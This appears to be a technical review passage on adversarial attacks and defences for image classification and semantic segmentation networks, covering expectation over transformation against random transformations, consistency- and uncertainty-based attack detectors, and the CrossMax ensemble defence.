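Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT to attack Inception-v3 defended by random resizing and padding. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet images with a budget of 0.031 on a range of 0 to 1, or about 8 out of 255. Each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, and counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on all ten of ten random draws. Every attack succeeded, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. Xie and colleagues had reduced the same classifier's accuracy only to 32.8%, with a slightly larger budget.

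Athalye and his co-authors blame the weakness of the 21-pattern attack on overfitting. Xie and colleagues' figures support this, at least for the Carlini-Wagner version. The defended network's accuracy was 0.6% on the 21 patterns used in the attack and 62.9% on freshly drawn ones. An attack that draws new patterns at every step cannot overfit to a fixed set.

The successful attack took 1,000 steps with 30 patterns each, or 30,000 gradients per image. That is more than twice the number of patterns, so computing a gradient for every single one would not have been impossible either. It was also far more than necessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attack without averaging, using 200 steps and one random pattern in each. It still succeeded on all images, although it could have met at most 1.6% of the patterns.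 (They describe their repeat as untargeted, which would make it easier than the original.)

A related defence cuts 30 random patches of 90 by 90 pixels from each image and classifies the image by a vote across them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also used EOT to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 0% under this defence. Gao and colleagues then reached a 99.0% success rate by attacking one random patch per step and making each step smaller.

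Athalye and colleagues argue that the extra computation caused by randomness does not make a defence more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but succeeds just as often. In this case the attack needed little extra computation anyway, since 200 gradients is a modest number even for an attack on an ordinary classifier.

### Random transformations on DeepLab v2

Arnab and colleagues ran a parallel test on segmentation with the three-scale DeepLab v2. They used four transformations that leave every pixel in its place, so that the labels still fit the image afterwards:

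- JPEG compression at a random quality between 50% and 100%
- Gaussian blur with a random width of up to 2 pixels
- colour jitter, which changes each pixel by up to 30 in a colour space of hue, saturation and brightness
- conversion to greyscale with random weights for red, green and blue.

On clean images, none of the transformations changed the IoU by more than about 2%. The next table shows the IoU under the ten-step targeted attack at a budget of 8. Each row is a transformation the network applies, and each column is the one the attacker prepared for. For the prepared attacks, Arnab and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random samples in each step.

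| Network applies | Attacker ignores transformations | Prepared for JPEG | Prepared for blur | Prepared for colour jitter | Prepared for greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 47.7 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 31.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| Colour jitter | 33.5 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Greyscale | 25.2 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 32.0 | 13.6 |
| Nothing | 15.5 | 11.6 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 24.4 |

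JPEG compression raises the network's IoU from 15.5 to 47.7 when the attacker ignores it, but by only about four points when the attacker prepares for it. Against a prepared attacker, blur raises IoU by about three points, colour jitter has almost no effect, and greyscale conversion does slightly worse than no transformation.

Even the four points for JPEG are probably not real protection. JPEG compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so Arnab and colleagues computed the gradient as though compression had left the image unchanged. This approximation weakens the attack. A perturbation prepared for colour jitter, which needs no such approximation, reduces the JPEG-protected network to 17.2, while one prepared for JPEG itself reduces it only to 19.7.

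None of the four transformations resizes the image, so the table is only indirect evidence about random resizing on a segmentation network. The random-size attack of Gu and colleagues, which is in effect EOT with one sample per step, provides more direct evidence. It left PSPNet almost useless at both 75% and 100% scale, so a defence that picked a random size between the two would hardly have helped.

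### Keeping the transformation secret

A defence sometimes works much better when the attacker does not know which transformation to prepare for. If the attacker prepares for JPEG or blur but the network converts the image to greyscale, the attack does little damage and the network keeps an IoU of about 50. That is twice its IoU against an attacker who prepares for no transformation.

An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can still prepare perturbations for greyscale, because these transfer best. They bring the IoU down to between 13.6 and 22.4 under all four transformations, and to 24.4 if the network applies none. Keeping the transformation secret then raises the IoU by four points with blur, less than one with colour jitter and not at all with JPEG. The attacker could also average over all four transformations, which Arnab and colleagues did not try.

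Their paper leaves open why greyscale carries over so well, but the gradient may explain it. The three channels of a greyscale image are copies of one weighted sum of red, green and blue, so the gradients for those colours usually have the same sign. The attack then changes all three by the same amount, which produces a pattern of light and dark. A change of +8 in every channel survives conversion to greyscale at full strength, whereas changes of +8, +8 and −8 shrink to about +2.7 with equal weights. JPEG usually stores brightness in more detail than colour, so a brightness pattern should also survive compression relatively well.

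A defender who uses random resizing has even less to keep secret. An attacker who does not know the range of sizes can sample from a wide one, as Gu and colleagues did. The perturbation then has to work under more conditions, including some the defender may never use, which can weaken the attack. The table shows this effect for greyscale. On untransformed images, the attack prepared for greyscale leaves an IoU of 24.4, while the ordinary attack leaves 15.5.

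### Camera distance as natural resizing

A road sign's size in the image changes as a camera approaches it, even without a resizing defence. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this makes attacks on real signs mostly harmless, because a car would misread a perturbed sign only within a small range of distances.

Their experiment differs from the description that Arnab and colleagues give of it. The signs were not made from photographs taken at 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues photographed real stop signs from a car, cropped the photographs, computed perturbations for the crops and printed them on A4 paper. Only then did they photograph each print from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and run YOLO, an object detector, on the results. The table shows how often it found the sign, for perturbations computed on YOLO itself:

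| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack cut the detection rate by more than half at 0.5 metres but made no real difference at 1.5 metres. At that distance the detector already missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so the attack could not lower the rate much further.

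Distance did not protect against a second set of perturbations, computed on a traffic sign classifier. The one-step version lowered detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues point out that these perturbations were coarser and so easier to make out from further away. This part of the experiment used only 30 signs, so the drop at 1.5 metres is from about nine signs to two, but it suggests that each perturbation works best at a particular distance, which need not be the shortest.

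Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which appeared in the same month, showed that EOT can produce such examples for classifiers. Its two-dimensional examples had to keep fooling the classifier under random rescaling, rotation, shifts, noise and changes of brightness. Across 1,000 images with random target classes, Inception-v3 classified 96.4% of random views as the target class and 0.9% as the true class.

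For solid objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues treated the rendering of the object as the transformation. They chose random camera distances, angles, lighting and backgrounds, and averaged the loss over 40 views in each step. Rendering is slow, so they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next. They then 3D-printed two of the objects and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10.

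These were classifiers, while Lu and colleagues had tested a detector, which also has to locate the sign. But later that year, Lu and two of the same three colleagues reported physical objects that fool detectors, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They needed large perturbations, which agrees with the turtle experiments, where a wider range of views generally required a larger perturbation. The need for large perturbations is less of an obstacle for someone who paints a sign than for an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews a decade of attacks and defences and still describes the networks in automated vehicles as vulnerable.

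An attack that works under one range of conditions may fail outside it. Arnab and colleagues mention traffic signs that another group had perturbed to work at several distances. The signs failed to fool the detectors that Lu and colleagues later tried. Arnab and colleagues suspect that the attack had left out some real-world transformations.

### When the gradients are too noisy

Random resizing varies only the size and position of the image. Later defences use many more kinds of change, which makes the gradients noisier and can defeat plain EOT. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of blurs, noise, colour changes, crops and other operations in random order. The paper that introduced BaRT reported much higher accuracy under attack than earlier defences had achieved.

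Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found two weaknesses in how researchers had tested such defences. The first is that the original test of BaRT replaced the transformations with small neural networks trained to imitate them, because some transformations have no usable gradient. Each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels further. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an attack through these networks left accuracy at 52.3%, while using exact gradients wherever they exist reduced it to 25.2%.

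The same applies to random resizing. Enlarging an image from 299 to 330 pixels moves the far corner by 31 pixels even before padding. Resizing is linear, so an attacker can easily compute its exact gradient.

The second weakness is sampling noise. For a smooth and convex problem, the error of an attack after $T$ steps is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the gradient estimates. Without noise the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. With a lot of noise, halving the error takes four times as many steps.

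Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence they could from 33 types of transformation, all with usable gradients, and tuned it automatically for robustness. On Imagenette, it had 89.0% accuracy on clean images. Their own attack, with a budget of 16, reduced this to 6.3%. Plain EOT with the same budget reduced it only to 70.8%, so testing with plain EOT alone would have made the defence look successful.

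The attack combines three changes. It averages the class scores over the samples before computing the loss, and uses the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score as the loss instead of cross-entropy. In the backward pass, it gives more weight to the network's skip connections, which carry signals past groups of layers and seem to vary less between samples. It also keeps several running averages of earlier gradients, each with a different memory length. Accuracy fell to 23% with only the running averages and to 51% with only the other two changes.

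Averaging scores first also worked best when Dong and colleagues attacked several classifiers at once. In both cases, one perturbation has to fool many versions of a model. But a randomised defence has unlimited versions, and the attacker sees only a few of them in each step.

The attacks were less effective on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images. With a perturbation budget of 8, plain EOT reduced the defence's accuracy to 33.8%, and the improved attack reduced it to 29.9%. The defence kept some robustness, but two classifiers trained on perturbed images, without any random transformations, kept more than 45% accuracy.

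A high score under plain EOT is therefore weak evidence that a highly random defence is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs of a masked gradient, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. But in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a random defence can mask its gradients without showing these signs.

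### Randomness and accuracy

A defender could respond by adding more randomness. Gao and colleagues argue that this cannot work in the long run, because a useful classifier must give the same answer whichever transformation the defence draws. As a classifier gets closer to this, the random draw has less effect on its answers, for attacked images as well as clean ones.

They illustrate this with a single number $x$ in place of an image. It comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier looks at the sign of $x$, and an attacker may shift $x$ by 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 before classification. The defender can then move the decision boundary from 0 to 1 to suit the shifted data, which corresponds to retraining, and finally take a majority vote over many random draws. The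 first two columns of figures follow from the formulas of Gao and colleagues, and multiplying them gives the third:

| Version | Correct without attack | Share of these that survive the attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, boundary moved | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

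Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. By that measure, the random shift helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the defender recovers accuracy. With the majority vote, accuracy and robustness both return exactly to their original values. The last column shows that, at this budget, half of all inputs stay correct under attack in every version, so the apparent gain comes entirely from inputs that the defended classifier gets wrong without any attack.

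Experiments with real networks show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette classifiers. After they fine-tuned the classifiers on transformed images, accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, and their attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* shows in its appendix that a low attack success rate can be misleading, using added noise on CIFAR-10. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, on a range of 0 to 1, a classifier not trained on noisy images resisted 98.9% of targeted attacks. But it labelled only 14.7% of the clean images correctly, when guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. After fine-tuning on noisy images, its clean accuracy was 77.9% and the attack succeeded 29.5% of the time, so added noise can leave some resistance but reduces accuracy. With even stronger noise,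 on ImageNet, averaging over samples began to help the attack. For the same number of gradients, 100 steps with ten samples each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one sample each.

Xie and colleagues could use random resizing without changing their classifiers because sizes between 299 and 330 pixels hardly affect accuracy. But these sizes vary so little that an attacker barely needs to average over them. A much wider range would make the gradients noisier, but it would also cause more errors on clean images, as happens with DeepLab v2 at half size. Training on all the sizes could recover some of the accuracy, but Gao and colleagues' argument implies that it would also make the network respond more similarly at different sizes, so that a single attack could more easily work on all of them.

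Randomness is more useful against attackers who cannot compute gradients and must learn from a limited number of queries. Each output depends partly on a random draw, so the attacker cannot easily tell a small improvement from luck. Gao and colleagues expect this to slow down an attacker with few queries. An attacker with enough queries may work out which transformations the system uses and average over them on another computer.

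## Detecting attacks by comparing predictions across scales

If a perturbation loses its effect when the image is resized, a defender can use that change to detect the attack. The detector segments the image and a rescaled or blurred copy, then flags the image if the two label maps disagree. It does not have to recover the correct labels. In a car, an alarm could prompt the planning software to stop relying on the camera temporarily.

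Xiao, Deng and colleagues tested this idea on road scenes in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018). They computed the mIoU between the two label maps and used clean images to find out how much disagreement is normal. They call this a test of scale consistency, but their copy of the image is blurred and keeps its original size.

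### Blurring compared with resizing

The test uses Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, at widths ($\sigma$) of 0.5, 3 and 5. If the width is in pixels, a pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels keeps roughly this fraction of its strength:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}.$$

A half-size copy can still hold a pattern that repeats every four pixels in the original image. A blur of width 0.5 leaves 73% of that pattern's strength, while a blur of width 3 removes almost all of it. The wider blur halves the strength of even a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, so its effect on detail is closer to shrinking the image to an eighth of its size than to half.

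Blurring removes detail but does not change how many pixels a car covers, so the network's filters still span the same part of the scene. The blurring test therefore covers only the loss of detail, which is probably the less important reason why perturbations fail at other sizes.

### Scores before and after the attacker adapts

Xiao and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, a dilated residual network (DRN) and a deep layer aggregation network (DLA), on Cityscapes and BDD100K, a set of driving videos. They trained both networks on randomly rescaled images so that they would tolerate changes in size.

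In both attacks, the attacker chooses a complete label map for the network to output. Cihang Xie and colleagues used one of them, dense adversary generation (DAG), to make the perturbations they added together. In each step, DAG optimizes only for the pixels that do not yet have their target label. Houdini uses a different loss that combines the network's confidence with a direct measure of how wrong the labels are. The target maps included a picture of Hello Kitty, a single class for the whole image and, on BDD100K, a street without cars.

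The results are AUC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. At 0%, every attacked image scores lower than every clean one.

For the adaptive attack, Xiao and colleagues put the blur in front of the network as an extra layer and computed the gradient through it. The table gives the AUC on Cityscapes before and after this change:

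| Network | Blur width | DAG, Hello Kitty | Houdini, Hello Kitty | DAG, single class | Houdini, single class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN | 0.5 | 95 → 67 | 99 → 78 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| DRN | 3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 |
| DRN | 5 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 71 |
| DLA | 0.5 | 98 → 75 | 100 → 81 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| DLA | 3 | 100 → 24 | 100 → 34 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
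| DLA | 5 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 95 |

With the Hello Kitty target, detection using the wider blurs falls from perfect to far below chance. A defender could reverse the rule and flag images whose two maps agree unusually well, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary level of agreement.

The single-class target remains easy to detect, but Xiao and colleagues don't explain why. The reason may be how mIoU treats stray labels. Suppose the network labels every pixel of the original "road", but labels 1% of the blurred copy "car" and the rest "road". The IoU is then 99% for "road" and 0% for "car", so the mean is 49.5% if it includes classes that appear in only one of the two predictions.

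On BDD100K, the target that evades detection is the street without cars. With a blur of width 5, the detection AUC for this target on DRN falls from 100% to 8% under DAG and to 0% under Houdini. The Hello Kitty target, which evaded the same test on Cityscapes, still has an AUC of 84% under DAG. An attacker can try several targets and keep one that evades detection, and wrongly predicting a street without cars is more dangerous than predicting a cartoon.

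### Why agreement is easy to fake

The detector checks whether two label maps agree, not whether they are right. An attacker can therefore give both copies the same false target map, $y^*$. If $B_\sigma$ is the blur, the attack minimises

$$L\big(f(x+r), y^*\big) + L\big(f(B_\sigma(x+r)), y^*\big).$$

This is a multiscale attack with a blur in place of the resizing map $R_s$. A blur is linear and its kernel is symmetric, so backpropagating through it means blurring the gradient. An attacker who does not know which of the three possible widths the detector uses can include all three, which requires four gradients per step instead of one.

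A detector that actually resized the image would have the same weakness. An untargeted multiscale attack may produce different wrong labels at each size, which the detector would catch, but an attacker can avoid this by using the same target map at every size. Arnab and colleagues' perturbations caused errors at all three scales of DeepLab v2, but their IoU scores do not measure whether the wrong labels agreed across scales.

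The scores before adaptation probably also make detection look more reliable than it is. DAG stops pushing a pixel once it has the target label, so many pixels may end up just past the decision boundary, where a slight blur can flip them back. Random resizing looked strong against DeepFool for a similar reason.

However, Xiao and colleagues allowed the adaptive attacker large perturbations, with a root-mean-square size of up to 0.06 on a range of 0 to 1, or about 15 out of 255. A perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 8 out of 255 has a root-mean-square size of at most 8, so the blur test might detect attacks somewhat better under that limit.

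### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao and colleagues recommend a different detector, which compares crops of the image:

1. Cut out a random square of 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Cut out a second square, shifted by between 32 and 64 pixels in each direction.
3. Segment each square separately.
4. Compute the mIoU between the two label maps where the squares overlap.
5. Repeat this for $K$ pairs and average the results.

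The squares overlap by 77% to 88% of their area, so most pixels appear in both, but with different surroundings. On a clean image, the labels for these pixels mostly agree. A perturbation computed for the whole image may rely on context that a crop cuts off.

The AUC on Cityscapes is between 91% and 98% with one pair and 100% with five or more. Five pairs contain about 1.25 times as many pixels as a full 2048 by 1024 Cityscapes image, and 50 pairs contain 12.5 times as many.

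The adaptive attack on this test draws $K$ new crops at each step and pushes the predictions for both the whole image and the crops towards the target map. It runs for about 300 steps, three times as many as the ordinary attack. The detection AUC stays at 100% on Cityscapes with five or more pairs, and at or above 93% on BDD100K with 50 pairs.

### Is the number of crops the reason?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attack fails because there are too many possible crops to search. Their rules for choosing crops allow about 630 million pairs on a full-size Cityscapes image. But Xie and colleagues made the same kind of argument for random resizing, which expectation over transformation defeated. The attack's success depends on how much the gradients vary from crop to crop rather than on the number of crops.

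The crops probably vary less than their number suggests. If a convolutional network shrinks its internal maps by a factor of 8, it gives two crops the same labels wherever they overlap, apart from edge effects, when their positions differ by a multiple of 8 pixels in each direction. That leaves 64 different alignments, 8 horizontal by 8 vertical. The edges matter because many networks use context from far away, but a shift of a few pixels changes that context only slightly.

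The attacker also had enough samples, since 300 steps with $K = 50$ cover 15,000 crops, far more than it took to break random resizing.

A better explanation may be that the adaptive attack was weak. With one pair of crops on Cityscapes, it is easier to detect than the ordinary attack in seven of eight comparisons. On DRN, for example, the AUC for DAG with the single-class target rises from 91% to 98%. An attacker could have avoided this by keeping the ordinary perturbation, so the optimisation did not work as intended.

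The published DAG algorithm has two features that could contribute to this. It stops as soon as the perturbation reaches the size limit, although it could keep improving the perturbation within that limit. It also counts a pixel in a crop only if the pixel's prediction still differs from the target in both the crop and the whole image. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the attack stops optimising for the crops once the prediction for the whole image matches the target map, even if the predictions for the crops do not.

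The Houdini version has neither problem and still failed to evade detection, so the patch test may have some real strength. But a better attack can overturn such a result, as Sitawarin and colleagues showed for a highly random defence. Nobody appears to have published a comparably careful attack on the patch test.

### Attacks on part of the image

The patch test works when an attack makes the whole label map wrong. Other researchers confirmed this in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), where the test scored between 90% and 100% against DAG and Houdini on two further networks. But an attacker may only want to remove the cars and pedestrians, and the test is weaker against these partial changes even when the attack isn't designed to evade it.

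For *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann ran the test with 50 crops of 256 by 256 pixels on Cityscapes images of half the usual width and height. The next table gives the AUC for four kinds of attack:

| Attack | FCN | PSPNet | PSANet | DANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image perturbed, all labels targeted | 100 | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| One fixed patch in the centre, all labels targeted | 71 | 66 | 65 | 67 |
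| Background perturbed, vehicles and people targeted | 57 | 57 | 61 | 57 |
| A few background patches perturbed, vehicles and people targeted | 51 | 57 | 50 | 59 |

Against perturbations in a few background patches, the detector is little better than guessing. Nakka and Salzmann believe that predictions on crops of a locally attacked image agree almost as well as those on crops of a clean one. This makes sense when about a tenth of the labels are wrong, as on PSPNet and PSANet. It is less obvious for the fixed patch on PSANet, where 60% of the labels are wrong and the detector still only reaches an AUC of 65%. Perhaps overlapping crops usually either both contain the patch, so the network makes similar mistakes on them, or both miss it.

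The detector from *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* generates a new street scene from the predicted labels and compares it with the photograph. It also does worse on most of the local attacks, scoring between 63% and 82% on all but one. Nakka and Salzmann's own detector measures how far the network's internal activations are from those typical of each class. It scores between 87% and 100% on the same local attacks, none of which was designed to evade it.

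### Detectors based on uncertainty

Comparing many crops takes time, so newer detectors look for signs of an attack in a single prediction. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses the network's uncertainty at each pixel, and Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the method to more attacks and to transformers. The main measure is the entropy of the class probabilities $p_c$ at a pixel, divided by its largest possible value for $C$ classes:

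$$E = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c.$$

With 19 classes, a pixel whose predicted probability is split 60 to 40 between two classes has a normalised entropy of 0.23, compared with 0.02 for a 99 to 1 split. Attacked regions often have high entropy. The simplest detector averages the entropy over the image and applies a threshold. Others feed several averages or the whole entropy map to a small classifier.

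Detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across five networks and many attacks. This figure uses the threshold that gives the best result on the test images, and a defender would not know that threshold in advance. Detection was generally harder on the two transformers, partly because the attacks changed fewer of their predicted labels.

The detectors did poorly against the untargeted iterative attack, although that attack is strong. It often left large areas with a single wrong label and low uncertainty. An attacker may not need to add an entropy term, because pushing the probability of a wrong class towards one lowers the entropy anyway. Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the segmentation network but not the detector, so their results do not cover an adaptive attack.

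In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) also criticise entropy detectors for failing when a network is overconfident. Their network predicts a string of bits at each pixel instead of one score per class. Each class has its own codeword, and any two codewords differ in half their bits. With four classes, the codewords could be 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. An output of 1000 then fits no class and no mixture of classes, even if the network predicts every bit with complete confidence.

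The detector measures this mismatch and compares it with the normal mismatch on clean images at the same level of confidence. It can be trained without attacked images and needs only one pass through the network. The whole decoding step is differentiable, which helps with training, but an attacker could use the same gradients to reduce the mismatch.

Newer tests still often use standard attacks. *EGRNet* (2026), a small segmentation network with a built-in detector, was tested against nine widely used attacks, including FGSM and adversarial patches. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) acknowledges that adaptive attacks can bypass many detectors.

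A more demanding test comes from Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*. Their network predicts both labels and distances, and the detector checks whether edges in the photograph, the label map and the depth map line up. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three pairs match too poorly. The adaptive attacker maximises

$$J_{\text{depth}} + J_{\text{seg}} - \tilde{\mu}\, J_{\text{con}},$$

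where the first two terms are the losses for distances and labels, $J_{\text{con}}$ measures how badly the edges match, and $\tilde{\mu}$ sets how much the attacker cares about evading detection. Klingner and colleagues argue that this is hard to optimise, because a change to the image that improves the match in one step can alter the predictions and spoil it in the next. They also used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack that had defeated most of the leading detectors for image classifiers.

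With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector catches up to 100% of perturbed ones, depending on the strength of the perturbation. At that setting, it would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms per second on video from a camera recording 30 frames per second, so a car could not brake for each one.

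## Classifiers that combine several resolutions

Using several resolutions to keep the prediction correct despite an attack is more ambitious than only detecting the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed such a defence in the paper where they write perturbations as sums over resolutions. They designed it for image classification, not segmentation.

They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32 by 32 pixel images with 10 and 100 classes. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without training on perturbed images. Other researchers later attacked a smaller version of the defence and reduced its accuracy to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

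### Four copies in one input

The defence prepares each image as follows:

1. Make copies of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side.
2. Add random noise to each copy, enlarge it to 32 by 32 pixels and add noise again.
3. Shift each copy at random by up to 3 pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
4. Stack the four copies into one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3.

A single network then classifies all the copies at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the first layer of ResNet-152, a large pre-trained classifier, with one that accepts 12 channels, and trained the network for a few more epochs. The learning rate had to be low, because at higher rates the network still did well on clean images but was much less robust. The idea of using several copies comes from human vision, in which the eye makes constant small movements and sees less detail away from the centre of view.

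DeepLab v2 runs its network separately on images of different sizes. Perturbations probably fail at its other scales mainly because the network responds differently to objects of different sizes. Here every copy enters the network at the same size, so a cat covers about as many pixels in the 4-pixel copy as in the original, but with far less detail. The design therefore uses the loss of detail but not the network's different response to object size. Because the resizing is part of the model, an ordinary gradient covers all four resolutions, and the attacker needs no special multiscale method.

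The noise is roughly three to six times as large as the attack's perturbation budget. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a range of 0 to 1.

### Predictions from inside the network

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small linear classifier to each layer, trained to predict the label from that layer's activations. Attacks on the network's final prediction fooled only the classifiers on the last few layers, while those on the other layers still mostly identified the original object. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise had little effect on layers in other parts of the network.

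The single-scale attacks on DeepLab v2 followed much the same pattern, and a joint attack on all three scales removed most of the protection. Whether a classifier's layers resist a joint attack better than these scales did depends partly on how the defence combines the layers' predictions.

### How CrossMax combines the predictions

The purpose of CrossMax is to keep one badly fooled layer from outweighing the rest, as it could in an average. Let $z_{n,c}$ be the score that predictor $n$ gives to class $c$. The rule has three steps:

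$$a_{n,c} = z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} z_{n,c'}, \qquad b_{n,c} = a_{n,c} - \max_{m} a_{m,c}, \qquad Y_c = k\text{-th highest } b_{n,c} \text{ over } n.$$

The first step shifts each predictor's scores so that its highest is zero, which stops a predictor from gaining influence through high scores for every class. The second shifts the scores for each class so that the highest from any predictor is zero. The third ignores the top scores for each class and uses the median for predictors of similar quality, or the third-highest for the layers of one network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

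Suppose three predictors see a cat, and an attacker has fooled the third into a very confident "car":

| Predictor | Scores (cat, dog, car) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3, 1 | 0, −3, −5 | 0, −2, −5 |
| B | 5, 4, 1 | 0, −1, −4 | 0, 0, −4 |
| C (fooled) | 2, 1, 14 | −12, −13, 0 | −12, −12, 0 |

The medians are 0 for "cat", −2 for "dog" and −4 for "car", so CrossMax outputs "cat". The average of the original scores is highest for "car" (5.3, against 4.3 for "cat"), and so is the maximum.

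Both subtractions matter, and so does their order. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined ten ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with a budget of 4/255. The full rule kept 22% accuracy. Taking the median with no subtraction, or with only the first subtraction, kept 4%. Accuracy fell to zero with only the second subtraction, or with both in reverse order.

### Which part provides the measured robustness?

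Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, in its version for randomised models. These are the accuracies under attack at a budget of 8/255:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network alone | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| CrossMax over its layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| CrossMax over three stages of one training run | 68.0% | 47.7% |
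| CrossMax over three networks, each already combining its layers | 71.9% | 48.2% |

The best earlier results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, were 73.7% and 42.7%, both from models trained on perturbed images. Adding a little of this training to the new defence raised its scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. Most of these tests used 128 images, so a score of 72% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

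The multi-resolution input accounts for slightly more than half of the best score on each dataset, and CrossMax accounts for the rest. But the first row does not isolate the effect of the resolutions, because the network already includes noise, shifts and colour changes. Isolating it would require two more models, one with four resolutions and no noise and one with noise at a single resolution. Gao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that noise can give a classifier some resistance even without any change of resolution.

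The 41.4% may also be too high. The same results list 32.8% after the first attack in the suite and 21.9% after the second. The paper does not explain the difference, but randomness is a likely cause, since an image that fools the network on one draw of the noise may be classified correctly on the next.

The result in the third row is the most suspicious. Its three predictors are copies of one network, saved after three consecutive epochs of training. Such copies should make similar mistakes, so one perturbation ought to fool all three with little extra effort. Yet combining them raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 27 points, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call somewhat surprising. CrossMax may have made the attack fail without making the network more robust.

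### Why CrossMax can mislead an attack

The formula suggests how this could happen. Step 2 subtracts the same number from every predictor's score for a class, so it does not change their order. If $a_{(1),c}$ is the highest score for class $c$ after step 1 and $a_{(k),c}$ the $k$-th highest, the result is

$$Y_c = a_{(k),c} - a_{(1),c}.$$

CrossMax scores each class by the gap between two predictors' values for it. If at least $k$ predictors rank a class first, both values are zero and stay zero under small changes to the image. When that class is the correct one, its score has no gradient, so the attack cannot find a direction that lowers it.

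For a wrong class, following the gradient can move a predictor away from that class. In the example, an attacker who wants the answer "dog" can raise its final score by raising predictor A's score for "dog", which is a step towards fooling the ensemble. Lowering predictor B's score for "dog" from 4 to 3 also raises the final score, from −2 to −1, even though it moves B, the predictor closest to choosing "dog", further from that choice. An attack that follows the gradient does some of both.

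When the predictors are nearly identical, the two terms in the gap have nearly identical gradients, which mostly cancel. This could explain the large gain from combining three stages of the same training run.

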